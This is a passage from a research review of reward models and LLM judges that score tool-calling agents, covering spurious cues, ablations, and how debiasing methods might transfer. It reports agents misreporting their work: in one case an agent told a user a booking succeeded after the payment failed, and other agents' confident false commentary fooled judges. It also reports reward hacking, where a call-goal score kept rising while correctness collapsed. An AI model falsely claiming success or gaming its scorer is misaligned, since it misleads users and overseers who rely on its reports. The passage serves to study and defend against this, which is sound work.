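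Renaming also doesn't hide who wrote a call. IBM's training data pairs correct calls from datasets with wrong calls written by models, so a scorer may learn to recognize the writer instead of the error. FC-RewardBench pairs calls the same way, and six of the models that wrote wrong calls for training also wrote 1,088 of its 1,500 wrong calls. The smallest of the six, Qwen2.5-0.5B, wrote 687 of them. The best-of-n results are therefore safer evidence, because authorship can't affect them.

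The results are weaker on multi-turn tasks. In the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard, using the 14-billion-parameter scorer to select answers improved all five Qwen3 policies but harmed all four xLAM-2 policies, compared with generating a single answer. The largest drop was from 67.0% to 61.6%. A shortage of multi-turn examples probably isn't the cause, since they make up 85,000 of the 180,000 training pairs. Only 10,000 pairs cover requests that the agent can't fulfil with the tools and information it has, which may explain why the scorer tends to favour making a call when no tool fits.

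### Pairs and balanced data in the Qwen team's ToolRM

The other ToolRM, by Li, Tu and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen team and academic partners, is a set of LLM judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers took tasks from seven public datasets, had five models answer each one, and scored every answer from 0 to 1 with a rule that compared it to a reference.

At first they trained a judge to predict these scores for single answers. The judge learned to imitate the distribution of scores in the training data and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. For example, if most training answers score 1, predicting 1 every time earns a good reward. They then switched to pairs, where the judge saw two answers to the same request and earned a reward of 1 for choosing the one with the higher score. They swapped the order in half of the pairs so that position would not reveal which answer scored higher.

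Both answers in a pair come from the same pool of five models, so the pairs don't contrast a dataset answer with a model's answer, as IBM's do. Authorship probably still gives some clue to which answer wins, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet presumably beats Qwen3-8B more often than it loses.

Li, Tu and colleagues chose 30,000 pairs from a larger pool, balancing the source datasets and the size of the score difference and giving priority to complex tasks. They measured complexity as the number of calls in the reference plus the number of arguments, so Plan A, with one call and three arguments, would score 4. They also gave the judge written criteria for which errors to penalise. Two ablations on TRBench-BFCL tested these choices.

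| Version of Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Accuracy | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.6% | |
| Full method | 71.9% | |
| Random instead of balanced sampling | 67.2% | Average complexity fell from 5.83 to 4.43 |
| No written criteria | 68.7% | Output length fell from 1,204 to 694 |

Random sampling lowered performance by 4.63 points, but it also made the tasks simpler, so this figure doesn't isolate the benefit of balance. Training on 40,000 pairs gave lower accuracy than training on 30,000, and the larger set had simpler tasks on average, which suggests that complexity matters. Removing the criteria lowered performance by 3.18 points, and the shorter reasoning may account for some of that drop.

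Neither ablation shows whether the judge relies less on a spurious cue. Suppose the plan with more calls is better in 900 test pairs and worse in 100, and a change to the training data raises accuracy on the 900 from 78% to 84% but lowers it on the 100 from 38% to 30%. Average accuracy rises from 74.0% to 78.6%, about as much as balanced sampling gained, although the judge has become less accurate on the pairs where call count misleads. The benchmark tests for only one such cue, position, by requiring the judge to be right in both orders. Part of the 14-point gain from training may therefore reflect less position bias.

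The labeling rule can also train the judge to prefer the wrong answer. It gives 0 to any answer with a different number of calls from the reference. With Plan A as the reference, an answer that moves the right meeting but repeats the lookup in the same message scores 0. An answer with a single call that moves the wrong meeting, `ev_240`, scores 2/3 because two of its three arguments match. Training on this pair would reward the judge for preferring the second answer. Balancing the data can't fix this, because the label itself is wrong.

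On ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, best-of-n selection with the trained judge scored 3.2 points higher than answering once. With 16 candidates, it scored 1.3 points higher than selection with the untrained judge.

### Step scorers on unfamiliar tasks

Li, Yao and colleagues claim to have reduced reliance on spurious correlations. They trained three step scorers from Qwen3-4B on pairs from the Berkeley and ToolSandbox tasks, then tested them on new pairs from those sets and on two sets absent from training, GTA and ToolTalk. The table shows the published accuracies averaged within each column.

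| Scorer | Berkeley and ToolSandbox | GTA and ToolTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 34.0% | 64.9% |
| Supervised, choice only | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| Supervised, with reasoning | 70.4% | 56.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 78.2% | 79.0% |

Supervised training improved the scorer's performance on familiar tasks by 20.4% but reduced it on unfamiliar ones by 13.6%, both in relative terms. Reinforcement learning improved performance on both, with a relative gain of 21.8% on the unfamiliar tasks. Li, Yao and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning makes the scorer rely less on patterns specific to the training data.

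The results fit that explanation, but the experiment didn't vary any cue. Supervised training could also have produced the same pattern by weakening the model's general reasoning. The high accuracy on familiar tasks might come partly from the scorer learning to recognise who wrote each action, since in pairs made from failed runs an LLM wrote the better action and the agent wrote the worse one. That wouldn't explain the gain on GTA and ToolTalk, where the better actions come from reference runs.

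### Rubrics learned from real outcomes

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, present RubricForge, which rewrites a judge's rubric without changing the judge. It is meant to stop judges from accepting failed runs that the agent reports as successful.

The search starts from a generic rubric, which Qwen2.5-7B uses to judge a few labelled runs. A language model then uses the wrong verdicts and the true outcomes to write a revised rubric. The method keeps the rubric whose verdicts most often match the outcomes of 26 validation runs. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, agreement rose from 17 to 20 of the 26. The final rubric has five criteria, such as whether the agent fulfilled the request and whether its tool calls ran without errors.

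The test covered 62 other runs, of which 10 had succeeded.

| Judge | Failed runs accepted (of 52) | Successful runs accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic rubric | 9 | 2 |
| Generic rubric with four examples | 17 | 3 |
| RubricForge | 6 | 2 |
| Rejecting every run | 0 | 0 |

RubricForge accepted a third fewer failed runs than the generic rubric, though the paper reports "about half". The two judges disagreed on only three runs, and RubricForge was right on all three. The paper reports a p-value of 0.248 for overall agreement and treats the comparison as a genuine near-tie. But three disagreements can't produce a significant result, since an exact test gives $2 \times (1/2)^3 = 0.25$ even when all three favour the same judge. The reduction in accepted failures comes from the same three runs and is just as uncertain.

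Both judges also rejected eight of the ten successes. RubricForge's AUC was 0.485, so its numerical scores ranked successful runs above failed ones no better than chance. On WebShop, a shopping simulation, RubricForge accepted 22 of 47 failed runs, and the generic rubric accepted 23. RubricForge's rank correlation with the true scores was slightly higher (0.41 versus 0.37), but its average error was larger.

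The three corrected verdicts involve misleading commentary. In one run, the booking tool returned a message that the payment amount didn't add up, but the agent told the user that the booking had succeeded. The generic judge accepted the run, but RubricForge rejected it. According to the paper, the run failed the criteria for authentication, order verification and request fulfilment. Failing request fulfilment makes sense because the booking failed, but authentication has little to do with the payment. The rubric may also introduce new cues. It treats repeated failed attempts as a sign of failure, so it could penalise an agent that recovers from an error and finishes the task.

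Quinn and colleagues found the largest improvement on airline tasks for an agent that wrote elaborate, confident commentary, with accepted failures falling from three of eight to one. These runs differ from the others in more than their commentary, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the scorer relies on it.

### Comparing possible calls before making one

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, train a scorer to compare possible next calls. They define the value of a call $a$ in context $s$ as the probability that the task eventually succeeds:

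$$V^\star(s,a) = \Pr(y = 1 \mid s, a)$$

Replay would estimate this by trying each call many times. A log of past runs shows only what followed the call that the agent made, so the researchers estimate the values of alternatives from three sources:

- logged runs that reached a similar point and continued with different tools
- a simulator based on how often each tool follows another in the logs
- an LLM that imagines how the task would continue after each choice.

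The scorer learns to predict each value and the difference between the two values in a pair. During GRPO, the policy proposes several calls and the scorer picks which one to make next. The values it predicts for the chosen calls also count towards the reward for the whole run.

The resulting agents succeeded on an average of 49.7% of tasks across three benchmarks and two base models, 9.9 points more than the strongest earlier method. GPT-4o judged whether each task had succeeded from the record of the run, so these figures may reflect the biases of language-model judges.

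| Version | Average task success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 49.7% |
| Scorer doesn't pick the calls during training | 43.7% |
| Scorer's values left out of the reward | 44.4% |
| No training on the difference in value | 41.9% |
| No LLM comparisons | 43.9% |
| No simulator pairs | 38.6% |

The simulator pairs contributed the most, but they may teach the scorer to favour familiar sequences of tools. The simulator draws the reliability of each transition from a distribution with the average

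$$\bar r_{ij} = \frac{q_{ij}\,n_{ij} + \lambda}{n_{ij} + 2\lambda}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of times tool $j$ followed tool $i$, $q_{ij}$ is that number as a share of all transitions from $i$, and $\lambda$ is a smoothing constant. Suppose `update_event` followed `find_event` in 80 of 100 cases and `get_event` followed it in five. With $\lambda = 1$, the average reliabilities are 0.79 and 0.18. Nothing in this calculation depends on whether the tasks succeeded. The simulator also gives each tool a success probability, but it bases that on the overall success rate of the logs and not on the tool's own record.

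The value of a sequence is the product of these probabilities, so each additional call lowers it, even a necessary one. Popular transitions and short sequences may be better on average, which would explain why the simulator pairs help. But favoring them would mislead the scorer on tasks that need an unusual tool or an extra step. The experiments do not test such tasks separately.

All three sources compare different tools rather than different arguments for the same tool, so this training wouldn't teach the scorer to prefer `ev_204` to `ev_240`.

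### Changing what the scorer sees

*Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), which trained agents that work with images, provides the most direct evidence that a developer can remove a cue from an action scorer. One version of the reward scored each call by whether its stated goal suited the task. Late in training, this score kept rising while the reward for correct answers collapsed, and image searches approached four per run. Two other versions also scored the information the call obtained. With these, the reward for correct answers remained stable, and image searches stayed near 0.5 per run.

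Image zooming settled at the same rate in all three versions, so the better rewards seem to have reduced needless searches without suppressing tool use in general. These are single training runs, but they suggest that a scorer should receive the output of each call. The necessity judge of Yang, Zhang and colleagues doesn't receive it.

*R2E-Gym* (2025) trained a scorer to predict whether a coding agent has fixed a bug. The researchers then retrained it with part of the input removed and used each version to choose among 26 attempts.

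| What the scorer sees | Accuracy | Bugs fixed by the chosen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Final code change and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| The same without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Final code change only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

The paper infers that the full scorer relies on heuristics such as confident remarks, but the ablation shows only that the removed text helps predict success. Some of that help may be legitimate, since a trajectory can contain test results. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) also warns that scorers that don't run the code can react to style.

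Combining the scorer with executed tests worked better than removing its input. *R2E-Gym* used the scorer to make a shortlist and tests to choose from it. This fixed 51.0% of bugs, compared with 43.7% for tests alone. However, for most bugs, fewer than a fifth of the tests distinguished correct changes from wrong ones, and a few tests favoured the wrong change.

*Gaming the Judge* measured how much judges still relied on an agent's commentary after hardening, by rewriting the commentary while keeping the actions the same. The remedies were a warning about the commentary, a list of required outcomes, and repeated or longer judging. Each helped in some cases, but none made the judges fully robust. Judges that better resisted false commentary also rejected more real successes, as did judges that weren't shown the commentary. The paper concludes that the remedies mostly made judges stricter and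 did little to help them tell real progress from false claims.

A developer can also write the scorer before any candidates exist. *Veritas* (2026) generates a checking program from only the task and the environment's initial state. Such a program can't be tailored to the style of particular candidates, but it may still read the agent's messages when it runs.

### Would the text methods transfer?

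Without direct experiments, one can judge transfer only from how the methods work, so the points below are analysis and not findings.

Plans have one clear advantage over essays, which is that a short program can make many edits that leave a plan's effect unchanged.

| Edit | Are the original and edited plans equally good? |
|---|---|
| Reorder the argument keys in a call | Yes |
| Rename a tool everywhere it appears | Yes, if its description explains what it does |
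| Swap two calls that only read data | Yes, if neither needs the other's result |
| Make a true comment more confident | Yes, if the score should cover only actions |
| Repeat a lookup | No, because it uses time and quota |

*EnvFactory* (2026) also notes that equally valid runs may differ in the order of independent read-only calls and in the values of parameters such as `limit`.

CROME's tie loss could use the reordered keys and swapped reads directly, because both plans answer the same request. Renaming is different, since it also changes the catalogue, which is part of the scorer's input. The Bradley-Terry formula compares scores only within one input, so scores under two catalogues may differ by a harmless constant. Instead of making the scores equal, a developer could make the gap between the better and worse plans equal:

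$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rename}} = \Big(\big[r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big] - \big[r(x',y'_+) - r(x',y'_-)\big]\Big)^2$$

Here $x'$, $y'_+$ and $y'_-$ are the renamed versions. This would give random names a purpose they don't have in IBM's recipe, where each pair appears under one set of names.

**Ties and wasted calls.** A tie is the wrong label when a plan's extra length is wasteful. If a developer labels a plan with a repeated lookup as equal to the plan without it, the scorer learns to ignore the waste. A soft label would fit better. Training the scorer to prefer the shorter plan with 55% probability gives a target gap of $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$, enough to break a tie but too small to outweigh a wrong argument. The developer still has to decide how much a needless call should lower the score. *EnvFactory* subtracts a length penalty from its reward, which requires the same decision.

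CROME's ties under unrelated questions are often unsafe for plans, because a needless calendar lookup is harmless and a needless deletion is not.

CROME's quality rewrites should be easier to adapt. A program can replace `ev_204` with `ev_240`, and running the plan on a test calendar can confirm that it now fails. Li, Yao and colleagues similarly inserted wrong actions into correct runs. Training on the resulting pairs improved accuracy on GTA by a relative 22% or more but made little difference on ToolTalk, so the choice of errors probably matters.

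Group DRO needs a group label for every pair. Labelling by call count is straightforward because, whatever the tools are, the better plan has more calls, fewer calls or the same number. Labelling by familiar tool names is harder because whether `send_email` is the familiar choice depends on the other tools in the catalogue. The developer would need a measure of familiarity that works across catalogues. The number of groups also doubles with each yes-or-no cue. Ten cues give 1,024 groups, which would leave about 176 of IBM's training pairs in each even if the pairs were spread evenly.

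Wrong labels are another risk. Agarwal and colleagues count every deviation from the reference as an error, so some of their "wrong" calls are probably valid alternatives. Just Train Twice could give such pairs more weight, and so could Group DRO if they were common in one group. Running both plans in a test environment first would catch many of these labeling errors.

Last-layer retraining looks easy to try on IBM's scorers because their last layer is already linear. For a pair of plans, the score gap is $w^\top(h_+ - h_-)$, so the developer would only need to fit new weights $w$ on a balanced set of pairs. Retraining can't help if the network hardly represents the error. If Plan A and the same call on `ev_240` have nearly identical features, no reasonable weights will separate them.

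DynaCF could use neutral edits to a plan to decide how much weight each pair gets. But if almost every pair depended on the same cue, all the weights would fall to the minimum and their relative sizes would hardly change. Direction removal suits confident comments because a developer can attach plain and confident comments to the same plans. It suits tool names less well because a name's familiarity may not correspond to one direction in the scorer's activations.

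CausalRM limits the information that can affect the score. This may be risky for tool calls, where a single digit can decide the outcome, because a limit chosen for essays might discard that digit. Plans with renamed tools could serve as DIAL's second domain with almost no extra work. DIAL still wouldn't correct for cues that renaming leaves unchanged, such as the right tool always coming first in the catalogue.

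REFORM and adversarial auditing may benefit the most from scoring actions instead of text. Both search for outputs that the scorer gets wrong, and it is hard to confirm whether a text output is good or bad. With actions, the developer can run a plan on a test calendar and check which meeting moved and who received a notification. For tools without a test copy, the developer would again depend on a judge to label the plans.
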